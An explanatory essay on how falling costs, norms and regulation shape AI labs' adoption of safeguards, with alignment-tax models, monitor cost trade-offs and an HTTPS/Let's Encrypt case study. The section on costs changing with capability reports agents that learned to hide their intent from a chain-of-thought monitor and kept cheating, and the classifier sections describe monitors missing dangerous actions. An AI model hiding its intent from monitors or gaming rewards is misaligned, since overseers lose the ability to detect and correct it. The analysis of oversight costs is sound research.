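# How falling costs of safety infrastructure change what AI labs adopt

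## The claim, and the costs and pressures it compares

AI labs are the companies that train frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and decide which safeguards to run on them. A lab can screen requests for dangerous content, monitor what its models do on a computer, confine them to an isolated part of the machine, or do none of these. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to write some practices into law.

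One claim in the economics of AI is that safety practices spread mainly when they become cheap to run. One rival claim is that they spread through norms, with labs adopting safeguards to protect their reputations, meet professional standards, or keep public promises. The other is that they spread through regulation, meaning legal duties backed by penalties.

These explanations predict different patterns of adoption. If cost matters most, use of a safeguard should rise soon after its price falls, even if the rules and the public mood have not changed. If norms or regulation matter most, use should rise after a scandal, a pledge or a new legal duty, even if the price has barely changed. In practice, these patterns are harder to separate because the causes affect each other. A law can create demand that funds the development of a cheaper tool, and legislators find it easier to require something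 that costs little.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of expert agreement on what safety researchers should work on, makes the case for the rival explanations. It says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods are not enough unless stronger incentives and accountability lead developers to use them. This is a fair challenge to the view that invention alone is enough, but a weaker one to the claim about cost, because a method can exist for years and still be too expensive or awkward for most firms to adopt.

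### Four kinds of cost

Safety infrastructure means reusable tools and systems that limit or detect harm. Sandboxes, for example, restrict the files, network and system functions a program can reach. Other examples are certificates that let a browser check a website's identity, monitors, and checks that a program performs on itself while it runs. Because the tools are reusable, one organisation can pay to build them and others can pay only to install and run them.

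"Cheap" can refer to any of four costs:

- One-off engineering, the work of building or installing a measure. Before a lab can train a model on people's ratings of its answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), its engineers have to write the software for doing so.
- Running overhead, the extra compute, memory, delay or money that a measure adds, usually given as a percentage. A lab that generates two answers to every request and keeps the better one pays an overhead of 100% in compute.
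- Friction for users, the effort or lost usefulness that a measure imposes on people. A programmer may have to approve each command before an AI agent, a model that acts through tools, can run it.
- Lost capability, where the model itself gets worse at something. OpenAI's first version of InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, scored lower on some question-answering and translation tests after that training.

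A lab can spread the cost of one-off engineering over all its customers, so a large lab may hardly notice it. Running overhead grows with traffic, so a large lab pays the most for it. Friction may show up in the accounts only as lost customers.

### The alignment tax

AI researchers use the term "alignment tax", or "safety tax", for everything a developer gives up by building a safe AI system instead of an otherwise similar unsafe one. LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry lists money, developer time, extra compute and weaker performance. The tax can be anywhere from zero, where a developer loses nothing by making the system safe and has no reason to deploy an unsafe one, to a maximum, where a safe system would be useless and the only choices are an unsafe system or none.

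According to Wiktionary, the term *alignment tax* goes back to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano described two ways of dealing with the tax. Labs and governments can pay it, accepting the extra cost to avoid deploying a system before it is safe. An EA Forum entry on the term adds that this may require persuading individual actors or coordinating a group so that all its members pay. Researchers can also reduce the tax, either by improving the kinds of algorithm that are easy to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align, until developers are willing to pay what remains.

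Christiano's distinction closely fits the dispute about adoption. Norms and regulation are ways to get labs to pay the tax, while the claim about cost is a bet on reducing it. A society can do both, and the disagreement is over which has done more to increase adoption so far and which should get additional funding.

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post written when ChatGPT was new, Jan Leike divided the alignment tax further into performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes. Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI until he resigned in May 2024, argued that each gives labs a different reason not to use alignment methods.

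A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned model. Leike converts it into money by asking how much more compute the aligned model needs, when it is used, to match the unaligned model. If it needs T% more, the tax is T%. A model that must always produce two answers and pick the better one has a tax of 100%. Leike gives a tax of 40% for a model that needs the best of four answers on a tenth of its tasks, but by his definition it should be 30%, because the model uses three extra units of compute, not four, on one task in ten.

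Leike thinks a performance tax puts a lab at the most direct competitive disadvantage. Customers who care about the weakened ability move to a rival whose model is just as capable but less aligned, and those who use a model through an API can switch easily. He writes that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. His example is DALL·E 2, an OpenAI image generator that launched with cautious safety measures that interfered with some legitimate uses. Its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer such measures and spread more widely. Leike notes that the products also differed in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

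A development tax is what a lab spends on researcher time, compute and human raters to align a model. Leike roughly guessed that this tax for InstructGPT was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model it was built on. Most of that expense did not depend on model size, so the same work would be a smaller share of the cost of developing a larger model. A high development tax discourages labs from starting alignment work.

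A time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment work adds before a model's release. Turning a raw model into an aligned product took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3 and about three by the time Leike wrote, because the team could reuse data and code. Every day of delay costs a lab sales to customers who would have used the unaligned model. A monopolist would lose those sales too, so the disincentive does not come from competition alone. Delay doesn't fit neatly into any one of the four kinds of cost listed above, since engineering, testing and repair can all cause it.

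The tax can be negative. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had a few examples to follow. Training the model to follow users' instructions more closely also made it a better product, so OpenAI didn't need a norm or law to make it do this. As Leike notes, that result leaves out the tax from content restrictions, which may well be positive.

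How much a safety tax adds to a lab's spending also depends on what it is a percentage of. Leike imagines a lab that uses AI systems to do alignment research, at a compute cost of 1% of the budget for its next model. A tax of 1,000% on that work would bring the total to 11% of the budget, which a lab could plausibly afford. Gooen (2026) makes a similar point about deployed systems in *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*. Gooen argues that the usual objection to expensive safeguards, that a rival without them will undercut any lab that pays for them, assumes the lab applies them to every task. If fewer than 1% of tasks carry catastrophic risk and the lab applies the safeguards only to those, the average overhead stays small. This argument depends on the lab being able to identify those tasks.

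All of this assumes that labs weigh safety against cost in a fairly orderly way. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a developer that will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety and chooses the measures that add the most safety for that loss. It also warns that developers do not always choose like this. A lab may adopt an expensive measure that its staff or the public can see and neglect a cheap one that nobody has asked about.

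### Why a lab may spend too little on safety

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than the person making the decision. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses the example of a car with faulty brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as its buyer, to explain why firms underinvest in preventing some harms. The people harmed when an AI system fails are often not its buyers. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) cites a recent attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to show that one firm's AI agents can harm another firm.

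Suppose a safeguard costs a lab $10 million a year and prevents $50 million of expected harm, of which only $6 million would have fallen on the lab through lost customers and lawsuits. Society would gain $40 million from the safeguard, but the lab would lose $4 million, so a lab that considers only its profits would not adopt it. The lab would adopt it if the cost fell to $5 million, or if the cost stayed the same but a new liability rule made the lab bear another $5 million of the harm.

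The gap widens for very large harms, because a firm cannot lose more than it owns. Askell and colleagues note that companies may therefore give too little weight to catastrophic failures. They also doubt that customers can correct this, since buyers can rarely judge how safe a complex model is and so cannot pay more for a safer one.

Companies can underinvest in safety even when every harm stays inside the industry. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model and several competing firms that build products on it, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. The damage affects the supplier only through the fee it can negotiate. That fee does not give the supplier the full gain from a safer model, so it may invest too little in safety. In Tsoy's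 analysis, a legal minimum for safety raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and might drive the supplier out of the market. The paper does not consider catastrophic risks.

Labs also face pressure to move fast. If the first company to build a system gains the most from it, a company that trims its safety work improves its own chances and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to trim too. Economists call this a race to the bottom. Lawfare quotes a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and feared that even if one lab wants to be responsible, "others can still cut corners to catch up". The argument holds only if being first is a real advantage, and Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers sometimes do better. They also ask why drug companies, which also gain from speed, do not race in this way. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and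 the market already make established industries bear the costs of their failures. That counts in favour of the rivals to the cost claim, at least where regulators know what to demand.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) grants that reputation can favor safety, since a risky release could damage users' trust enough to make safety the better long-term investment. It still expects the industry's high fixed costs and low costs per extra customer to discourage safety spending, but acknowledges that direct studies of the AI market were lacking.

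Defaults and gatekeepers complicate the comparison between cost, norms and regulation. A default is the setting in force when a user or developer does nothing. Most people leave settings alone, so a protection that is on by default reaches users who would never have looked for it. This removes the effort of choosing the protection, but not the overhead of running it. A gatekeeper is a firm, such as a browser maker or hosting company, whose choices set the terms for many others. It can switch on a default for millions of people, or make things harder for those who refuse a safeguard, without any new law. When adoption follows such a move, the gatekeeper's costs may explain it better than those of the people who complied.

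### Evidence from older computing

There are few direct studies of AI labs, so most of the evidence has to come from other fields. Computer security offers cases with long records and measured overheads: web encryption, browser sandboxing, and memory safety, which stops a program from reading or writing memory it has no right to use. In each case, we can compare the protection's overhead with when people adopted it.

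The comparison has some theoretical support. Tsoy writes a firm's cost per unit of output as c = a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety training data, a is the cost that remains with perfect training, b is the penalty for imperfect training and β measures how easily the model learns. Each extra piece of data reduces the cost by less than the one before. The safety part of the formula has the same mathematical form as one that Gordon and Loeb proposed in 2002 for the risk of a security breach. However, Tsoy arrived at it for different reasons, and the shared form does not prove that AI labs will behave as software firms did.

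Frontier labs differ from website owners at least in number. Millions of website owners decided whether to encrypt their pages, and their choices form a smooth trend. There are so few frontier labs that one chief executive's convictions, or one customer's contract, can change the overall pattern of adoption.

AI also changes faster, so an overhead measured on one model may not hold for the next, and costs can rise again. Leike expects that more capable models will at some point need new alignment techniques, because people will struggle to judge those models' work, and that savings on the old techniques will then be of little use.

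The hardest difference to allow for is how well the harms are known. Stolen passwords and hijacked computers were already familiar when software firms weighed their defences. Some AI harms are documented too, but Bengio and colleagues write that others remain uncertain and could be severe if they occurred. A lab deciding whether to guard against one of these uncertain harms can measure the safeguard's cost to the nearest percent but has to guess its benefit.

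## How cost enters the decision to adopt a safety measure

A lab that cares only about its profits adopts a safeguard when its own gain from the safeguard is at least as large as the cost. In symbols, it adopts when

B + P + R ≥ C.

B is the private benefit, meaning the harm to the lab that the safeguard prevents plus any sales it brings in. P is the expected penalty for going without the safeguard, which is the fine or damages multiplied by the chance of having to pay. For example, a one-in-ten chance of a $50 million fine adds $5 million to P. R is the reputational gain. C is the total cost, in money, of engineering, overhead, friction and lost capability. Harm to outsiders counts only where a court, a regulator or angry customers make the lab bear some of it.

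The left-hand side is the lab's adoption threshold, the highest cost at which it will adopt the measure. Norms raise the threshold through R and regulation raises it through P, while cheaper tools reduce C. Regulation raises the threshold only if it requires more than firms already do. *Environmental Policy and Technological Change* (Jaffe, Newell and Stavins, 2002) describes a study of insulation in new American homes between 1979 and 1988, which found that state building codes had no discernible effect. The codes may often have required no more than builders already did, or the study's measure of their strictness may have been too crude to detect an effect.

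The same study suggests that a dollar of cost can affect adoption more than a dollar of expected benefit. A given percentage cut in the cost of installing insulation raised adoption about three times as much as an equal percentage rise in energy prices, although under a standard financial calculation the two would have about the same effect. Buyers may focus on upfront costs, or they may discount future savings because nobody knows what energy will cost. The second explanation would apply more strongly to a lab, because the benefits it gets from safety measures are even harder to predict.

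### Ten labs and one safeguard

The effect of a price cut depends on labs' thresholds for adoption. In an invented example, ten labs are considering the same safeguard. The most they would pay, as overhead on their computing bills, is 0.5, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 20 and 30%. The price starts at 23.7%, the overhead of the early misuse filters that Anthropic described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), and then falls. The last column adds a penalty for going without the safeguard, equivalent to 4 percentage points of overhead for every lab.

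| Overhead | Labs that adopt | Labs that adopt with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 23.7% | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 3 | 4 |
| 5% | 5 | 9 |
| 1% | 9 | 10 |

When the overhead of a safety measure falls, the labs that newly adopt it are those whose thresholds lie between the old overhead and the new one. A fall from 23.7% to 21% adds no labs, while a fall from 5% to 1% adds four, though it saves only four percentage points. Engineers who cut the overhead by more than half, from 23.7% to 10%, would add only two labs and might conclude that overhead hardly affects adoption.

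The penalty has the same effect as cutting the safeguard's cost by 4 points, because a lab that loses 4 points by going without the safeguard will accept a cost 4 points higher to have it. The penalty adds one lab when the cost is 23.7% and four when it is 5%. A lower cost and a penalty can therefore reinforce each other. Cutting the cost from 23.7% to 5% adds four labs without the penalty and seven with it. They can also substitute for each other. Cutting the cost further, to 1%, adds four labs without the penalty but only one with it, because the penalty has already led almost all labs to adopt at 5%.

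These results depend on the invented thresholds. The last few points of overhead matter a great deal because half of the hypothetical labs would accept no more than 3%. If most thresholds were around 15%, cutting overhead from 20% to 10% would produce nearly all of the increase in adoption, and further cuts would barely add to it. Nobody has published the thresholds of real frontier labs.

Economists call this a probit model. Geroski's survey *Models of Technology Diffusion* contrasts it with the more common epidemic model, in which firms are slow to adopt a technology because they lack information about it. Either model can produce the S-shaped curve that adoption usually follows, so finding such a curve in the history of a safety measure does not show that cost drove its adoption. The models differ once the price stops falling, when use keeps rising in an epidemic model as word spreads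 but stops rising in a probit model unless something else raises the thresholds.

For some safeguards, such as safety training, a firm has to decide how much to buy. In Tsoy's formula, the cost of accidents falls as b/n^β, where n is the amount of training data. Suppose that β is 0.5 and the firm's output stays the same. The firm will buy data until the last piece saves only as much as it costs. If the price of data then halves, the firm buys about 59% more data and spends about 21% less on it. Its remaining accident costs also fall by about 21%, much less than the 50% fall in the price of data.

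### Using an expensive safeguard on few tasks

If a safeguard adds 200% to the cost of a task and a lab uses it on 1% of tasks, the blended overhead, averaged over all tasks, is 1% × 200% = 2%. Seven of the ten labs would pay an overhead of 2%, while none would pay 200%.

Gooen argues that labs can concentrate the safety tax on an AI system's most critical actions. Making 0.1% of actions 100 times as expensive adds just under 10% to the total bill. With that money, a lab could run many extra checks on those actions or give them to a separate model that it has vetted especially carefully. Gooen suggests that labs get better at recognising critical tasks, such as migrating a large company's database. They can also arrange the work so that everything critical passes through a few points, as a company does when it gives only a few employees access to its bank account and has everyone else send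 them requests. Gooen concedes that the argument fails if risk is spread widely across tasks, but doesn't expect it to be.

The 2% figure leaves out the cost of finding the dangerous tasks. A lab has to screen every task, and then pay for the full safeguard on every task that the screen flags, including harmless ones. So the blended overhead is really

s + f × m,

where s is the overhead of the screen, f is the share of tasks it flags and m is the extra cost of the safeguard on each of those. Suppose that 1% of tasks are dangerous, and that the screen catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It then flags 5.85% of all tasks, and the safeguard costs 11.7% overall instead of 2%, before the lab has paid for the screen. One dangerous task in ten still gets no extra protection.

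*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports how well probes screen for conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. The probes are very small classifiers that read the internal activations a model has already computed, and they cost about a millionth as much to run as monitors made from language models. At a threshold that flagged only 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, and the best language-model monitor caught 55%.

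If 1% of a lab's traffic were high-stakes, a probe with those error rates would keep the 200% safeguard's average overhead across all traffic below 3%, but 57% of the high-stakes conversations would not get the safeguard. If the lab loosened the probe until it flagged 30% of ordinary conversations, it would catch far more of the high-stakes ones, but the overhead would be about 60%. Real traffic is probably harder to sort than the test data, from which McKenzie and colleagues had removed ambiguous cases. But they also found that training a probe on as few as 32 examples from the setting where it would be used improved it noticeably.

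A cascade makes the trade-off less severe. A cheap classifier screens every exchange and passes doubtful ones to an expensive classifier, so a false alarm from the cheap one uses some extra compute but does not bother the user. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade at Anthropic whose cheap classifier costs about a third as much to run as the expensive one and passes on about 10% of traffic. If running the expensive classifier on one exchange costs one unit, the lab spends an average of a third of a unit per exchange on the cheap classifier and a tenth on the expensive one, so the cheap one accounts for about 77% of the total. Once a lab rarely runs the expensive classifier, most further savings have to come from the cheap one.

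With AI agents, it can be hard to say which tasks are dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the company decides which of its coding agent's actions to block. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead unchecked, as do edits inside the user's project. A fast classifier checks all other actions, and a slower one reasons about those the fast one flags. The fast classifier alone would block 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two together block 0.4%. But the pair missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, compared with 6.6% for the fast one alone.

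In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the dangerous operation but misjudged whether the user had authorised it. The command that deletes a branch of code is the same whether or not the user asked for it, so a list of dangerous commands cannot be used to determine authorisation. Fifty-two cases is a small sample, but the problem seems general, because whether an action is dangerous often depends on what somebody wanted.

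*Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design, reports that OpenAI monitors every use of tools in the external deployment of its Astra model for signs of misalignment, and that the company acknowledges this takes significant compute. Monitoring every use makes sense if a misaligned agent could do harm at any step. Concentrating safety checks on the relevant requests looks more promising for dangers with a recognisable subject, such as questions about making weapons.

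### Costs that change as models improve

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, treats the safety tax as varying with capability. At each level of capability, the tax is the investment needed to keep the technology safe divided by the investment in capability.

Some problems have a solution that developers can keep applying at trivial cost, as builders do with fire-resistant materials, so the required investment levels off. Other problems grow with the technology. In computer security, every advance in the underlying systems gives attackers new openings, so defenders have to keep spending. Many problems are a mixture of the two. For example, error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, but they always use a little capacity.

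Cotton-Barratt expects the tax for a typical dangerous technology to rise to a peak and then fall. A weak technology needs little protection, and a mature one needs only measures that people have already worked out. In between, developers also have to pay for the research behind those measures. Whether they can all agree to pay probably depends most on how high the peak is. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% of spending on capability should be fairly easy to agree on, while one of 1,000 times that spending would take extraordinary coordination. A sudden rise is also harder to deal with than a gradual one. If a measure becomes more expensive, some of the ten labs that had adopted it may drop it.

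Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, build a rising tax into a model of a race between labs. Each lab divides its compute between performance and safety. Its safety s, the odds that it does not cause a disaster, is

s = A · X^α · p^(−θ),

where X is the compute it spends on safety, A is how productive that compute is, α is how strongly safety responds to more of it, p is performance, and θ is how quickly safety gets harder as performance rises. Performance grows with the compute spent on it, raised to the power β.

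If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, a lab that quadruples its compute for both safety and performance sees its safety, s, fall by about 29%, so that odds of 9 to 1 against a disaster become about 6.4 to 1. If θ is only 0.5, the same expansion raises s by 41%. Jensen and colleagues find that, in a race between identical labs, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely whenever θ is greater than α/β. This result concerns cheaper compute in general, which helps performance as well as safety. A higher A better represents a safeguard that becomes cheaper on its own.

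A safeguard can also become useless while staying cheap. Labs can monitor a model by having another model read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This costs little, but OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that when researchers trained agents too heavily to satisfy such a monitor, the agents learned to hide their intent and kept cheating. A lab may therefore have to forgo some of that training to keep the chain of thought informative, a sacrifice the paper calls a monitorability tax.

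OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* describes another form of the tax. A smaller model that reasons for longer can perform as well as a larger one and is easier to monitor, but it uses more compute. If labs didn't pay for the extra compute, the monitor would cost the same as before but catch less. The UK government's AI Security Institute interviewed 25 experts for *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which describes several ways today's oversight could get worse as AI systems become more capable.

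### Four tests of the cost claim

In the history of computer security, costs have often fallen and adoption risen around the same time. Four questions help establish whether the lower cost caused the adoption.

- Did adoption follow the price fall in time?
- Did places or firms facing the same price adopt equally?
- Did larger price cuts bring more adoption?
- What else changed at once?

A technology's price and its adoption can change at different times. In the United States, the quality-adjusted price of tractors fell most sharply before 1920, when few farmers bought one (Stokey, 2020, *Technology Diffusion*). Farmers adopted tractors rapidly between 1935 and 1948, when the price was roughly flat but rising wages made a labour-saving machine more valuable. A price cut may thus come long before adoption rises, because it leaves the price above almost everybody's threshold. Even a successful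 innovation can take years to spread. In a classic study of 12 industrial innovations that Stokey also describes, the time until half of the firms had adopted ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8.

If firms face the same price but behave differently, something other than price must explain the difference. Jaffe and colleagues cite a study of cars sold in America between 1978 and 1989. Legal fuel economy standards constrained the three big American manufacturers and affected the efficiency of their cars about twice as much as fuel prices did. Japanese firms already met the standards and responded only a little to fuel prices. European luxury brands hardly responded to either. Differences in private benefit can also make adoption uneven. American farmers, for example, adopted hybrid corn fastest where it added most to their harvests.

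The size of a cost cut is a poor guide to how many labs will adopt a safety measure when there are few potential adopters. Among the ten invented labs, a cut of 13.7 points leads two to adopt and a later cut of 4 points leads four, because the costs at which labs adopt are unevenly spaced. In a large group these gaps mostly smooth out, so the size of the cut is a good guide.

A lower price often comes with other changes. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that most subscribers would no longer pay for the extra text that auto mode's classifier processes. It also announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions a week later, and reported an experiment in which the classifier blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands while human reviewers caught 13.6%. If more people use auto mode afterwards, the price, the default and the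 new evidence could each be the reason. Enterprise customers kept both the charge and the old default for the time being, so comparing them with subscribers would not separate the effect of the price from that of the default.

### When adoption or expected rules lower the cost

Lower costs may lead to adoption, but adoption also lowers costs. Stokey notes that as more people use a technology, its quality typically improves and it becomes cheaper to adopt. It would therefore be hard to tell from a graph of falling cost and rising use which came first.

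Lower costs can increase adoption, and adoption can also lower costs. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2022) separates the two effects using American military production during the Second World War. The government ordered weapons because of the war, not because they had become cheaper, so lower prices can explain little of the growth in output. Costs still fell, and the paper attributes the fall in roughly equal parts to production experience and to progress that would have come with time. Software is very different from weapons, and the proportions may be quite different for safety tools, but it would be a mistake to assume that their costs fell entirely before adoption and independently of it.

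A rule can reduce costs before it takes effect. A lab that expects a law to require monitoring has a reason to develop a cheaper monitor in advance. If the cost then fell and the lab adopted the monitor before the law passed, the lower cost would appear to have caused the adoption, even though the expected law had prompted both. Research on energy gives some support to this worry. One study that Jaffe and colleagues review found that both higher energy prices and efficiency standards had led manufacturers to offer more efficient appliances.

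But rules do not reliably produce cheaper technology. Another study in the same survey looked at the equipment that removes sulphur from the smoke of American power stations. It found no sign that newer installations cost less, despite federal standards. Under some rules, a firm that finds a better way to control pollution then faces a stricter standard, which gives it little reason to look for one.

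The most convincing evidence that cost affects adoption would be a price fall unrelated to demand for the safeguard or to expected rules, such as one caused by faster general-purpose chips or a discovery in another area of research. Reported prices can also mislead. As Jaffe and colleagues point out, an industry that knows more than its regulator about the price of a new technology has an incentive to call it prohibitively expensive. Some of the price falls reported after a new rule may therefore only mean that firms have stopped overstating the price.

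## HTTPS: free certificates, browser pressure and the encrypted web

When someone opens a web page over HTTP, the web's original protocol, the page crosses the internet as readable text. Anyone who controls part of the route, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can read or alter it. HTTPS encrypts the connection. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of page loads in Google's Chrome browser using HTTPS rose from about 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% by around 2020.

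The certificates that a site needs for HTTPS became free at the end of 2015, but browser makers, the US government and Google, through its search engine, were also pushing sites towards HTTPS in the same years. The rise in HTTPS use is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that lower costs spread safety measures.

### What a certificate does, and what it used to cost

HTTPS stops outsiders from reading the traffic between a browser and a website, or changing it unnoticed. It also lets the browser check that it has reached the site named in the address bar. An eavesdropper can often still see which site a person is visiting and roughly how much data they send and receive. HTTPS does not protect against flaws in the site itself.

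The identity check depends on a certificate, a file that links a domain name, such as example.org, to a public key. The site keeps the matching private key secret and uses it at the start of a connection to prove that the certificate is its own. Anyone can generate a pair of keys, so a browser accepts a certificate only if a certificate authority has signed it. A certificate authority is an organisation that the browser's maker trusts to check who controls a domain.

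A signed certificate does not mean the site's owner is honest. In *Shedding Light on the Adoption of Let's Encrypt* (2016), Manousis, Ragsdale and colleagues found early evidence that people were getting free certificates for misspelled versions of well-known addresses and for sites that spread malware.

*Let's Encrypt*, a 2019 paper by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, who built the free certificate authority of that name, reports certificate prices from before the authority opened. In mid-2015, the five largest authorities that charged for certificates asked an average of $178 a year to cover one domain, with prices from $69 to $399. A certificate that also covered all of a site's subdomains cost $766 on average. Some smaller sellers charged as little as $5.

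The work of getting a certificate was often a bigger obstacle than the fee. An administrator had to choose a product, generate the keys with obscure commands, prove control of the domain, wait for the certificate (sometimes for days) and install it. Installation alone often took more than an hour. Administrators had to repeat most of this every year or so, and about 20% of certificates expired before their owners renewed them, which can cause browsers to show visitors warnings. In a 2013 study that Aas and colleagues cite, administrators had set up only 45% of certificates correctly, and about 13% so badly that some visitors could not reach the site.

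Site owners also worried that encryption would slow their pages down, but this fear was mostly out of date by the time Let's Encrypt opened. Aas and colleagues describe the performance overhead of modern encryption software as negligible for typical sites, so the remaining obstacles were mostly fees and inconvenience.

One certificate authority, StartCom, had already been giving away certificates for non-commercial use since 2011, but site owners still had to set them up by hand and pay to cancel one. The cancellation fee became a problem in 2014, when a software bug called Heartbleed exposed the private keys of many sites, which then needed to cancel their certificates. After four years of free certificates on these terms, most page loads were still unencrypted. Businesses did not qualify, so this only partly tested the effect of a zero price, but it suggests that the price of a certificate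 was not the only obstacle.

### How Let's Encrypt issues a certificate

Let's Encrypt began in 2012 as two separate projects. One was at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the other was at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. They merged in May 2013, raised money from donors, and opened the service to the public on December 3, 2015. Nobody at Let's Encrypt handles an individual request. A program on the website's server deals directly with the authority's computers, through a protocol called ACME:

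1. The program generates a pair of keys for an account and registers the public one with Let's Encrypt.
2. It sends an order listing the domain names that the certificate should cover.
3. For each name, Let's Encrypt replies with a random token and a list of ways to prove control of the domain.
4. The program usually picks the simplest, which is to put a file containing the token at a set address on the website. A stranger could not do this without access to the server.
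5. Let's Encrypt fetches the file and checks the token.
6. The program sends a formal request containing the site's public key, and Let's Encrypt returns a signed certificate.

The program can instead put the token in the domain's DNS records, the public directory that matches names to internet addresses. Let's Encrypt requires this method for a certificate that covers every subdomain, because it proves control of the whole domain, not just one server. In the 90 days before September 22, 2019, 86% of successful checks used the file and 13% used DNS.

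ACME has no separate procedure for renewal, so the program orders a new certificate before the old one expires. Let's Encrypt made its certificates last only 90 days, which was short enough to push owners towards automation but long enough for them to renew by hand if they had to. Certbot, a free program that the Electronic Frontier Foundation released alongside the service, also edits the server's settings, where administrators had made many mistakes.

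Automated checks can also be flawed. In early 2018 a researcher found that one of the original methods of proving control of a domain was unsafe on many servers shared by several customers. Let's Encrypt immediately restricted the method and later replaced it.

Aas and colleagues argue that Let's Encrypt's free certificates and its automation depended on each other. Let's Encrypt could not have afforded to give away millions of certificates if its staff had checked each one. If site owners had had to pay, an expired credit card could have stopped an otherwise automatic renewal.

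Let's Encrypt also needed browsers to accept its certificates. Browser and operating system makers decide which authorities to trust, and after they approve a new one, it can take years for most devices to get the updated list. Let's Encrypt avoided this wait because IdenTrust, an established authority, agreed to cross-sign its intermediate certificates, so devices that trusted IdenTrust also accepted certificates from Let's Encrypt. DANE, a free alternative published in 2012, required browsers to add support for it. No major browser did, and hardly any sites used it.

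### Who moved to HTTPS

For *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (2017), Felt, Barnes and colleagues counted page loads in Chrome and Firefox, using data from people whose browsers sent usage statistics to Google or Mozilla. They also scanned servers to find out which sites offered HTTPS and which offered it by default, meaning that they redirected visitors who arrived over HTTP. The scans measure how many site owners have adopted HTTPS, but a few huge sites account for much of what people read, so the browser data are needed to measure how much browsing is protected.

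Even the browser figures depend on how researchers count. Suppose someone reads nine HTTP pages from a Google search. If they open each in a new tab, 10% of their page loads use HTTPS. If they go back to Google's encrypted results between pages, the figure is about 50%. Felt and colleagues therefore used several measures, including how long each page stayed on screen.

By February 2017 most desktop browsing used HTTPS, and the share had risen by more than ten percentage points in 2016. Over the year to February 2017, the share of 100 leading non-Google sites that used HTTPS by default rose from 24% to 44%. Felt and colleagues also scanned about a million sites, most of them small, from a popularity ranking by the company Alexa. Between April 2016 and February 2017, the share of these sites that offered HTTPS at all rose from 30% to 40%, but the share that used it by default rose only from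 5% to 10%.

Felt and colleagues credit the growth among small sites to Let's Encrypt and to website-building services that had started to support HTTPS. For the leading sites, they point to public demand and to new browser features that worked only over HTTPS. A $178 certificate was a small expense for the hundred busiest sites, yet default HTTPS grew by 20 points among them, compared with 5 points among sites where the fee mattered more. Small sites may just have been slower to hear about the free certificates, but the fee cannot explain why the large ones switched to HTTPS.

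Let's Encrypt's users in its first year were mostly obscure sites. In *No domain left behind*, Aertsen, Korczyński and colleagues (2017) used public logs of every certificate it had issued up to September 2016 and found that 98% of the domains were outside Alexa's top million. J.C. Jones, an engineer who helped build the service, found that 90.4% of the domains had never had a publicly trusted web certificate, according to an analysis cited by Manousis and colleagues. By contrast, Aas and colleagues found that 75% of the sites that stayed in the top million from 2015 to 2019 and then used Let's Encrypt had previously had a certificate from another authority. For these sites, the free certificates saved money or work but did not add encryption.

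These counts overstate how many sites were encrypted, because some owners obtained a certificate and never used it. Manousis and colleagues found that only 54% of domains used theirs. Aertsen and colleagues scanned 25,000 domain names in November 2016 and found a working Let's Encrypt certificate on 63%. They treat that figure as a minimum, since some of the other certificates may have protected email or internal systems.

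Much of the growth came from hosting companies, which run websites for their owners. In September 2016, three firms accounted for 47% of the domains with Let's Encrypt certificates: Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, had 22%, the French host OVH had 19%, and the online shop builder Shopify had 6%. Among domains at hosting companies, more than 90% were on shared servers, the cheapest kind of hosting. Many of the sites had already existed for some time. In a sample of Dutch domains, the median age at the first certificate was over two years in every month.

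A hosting company faces very different costs from a single site owner. At $69 a certificate, a host with a million customers would have paid $69 million a year to encrypt all their sites, or somewhat less with a bulk discount. With free certificates and ACME, it could write the software once and turn on HTTPS for everyone. Many customers never decided whether to use HTTPS, so their adoption thresholds hardly mattered.

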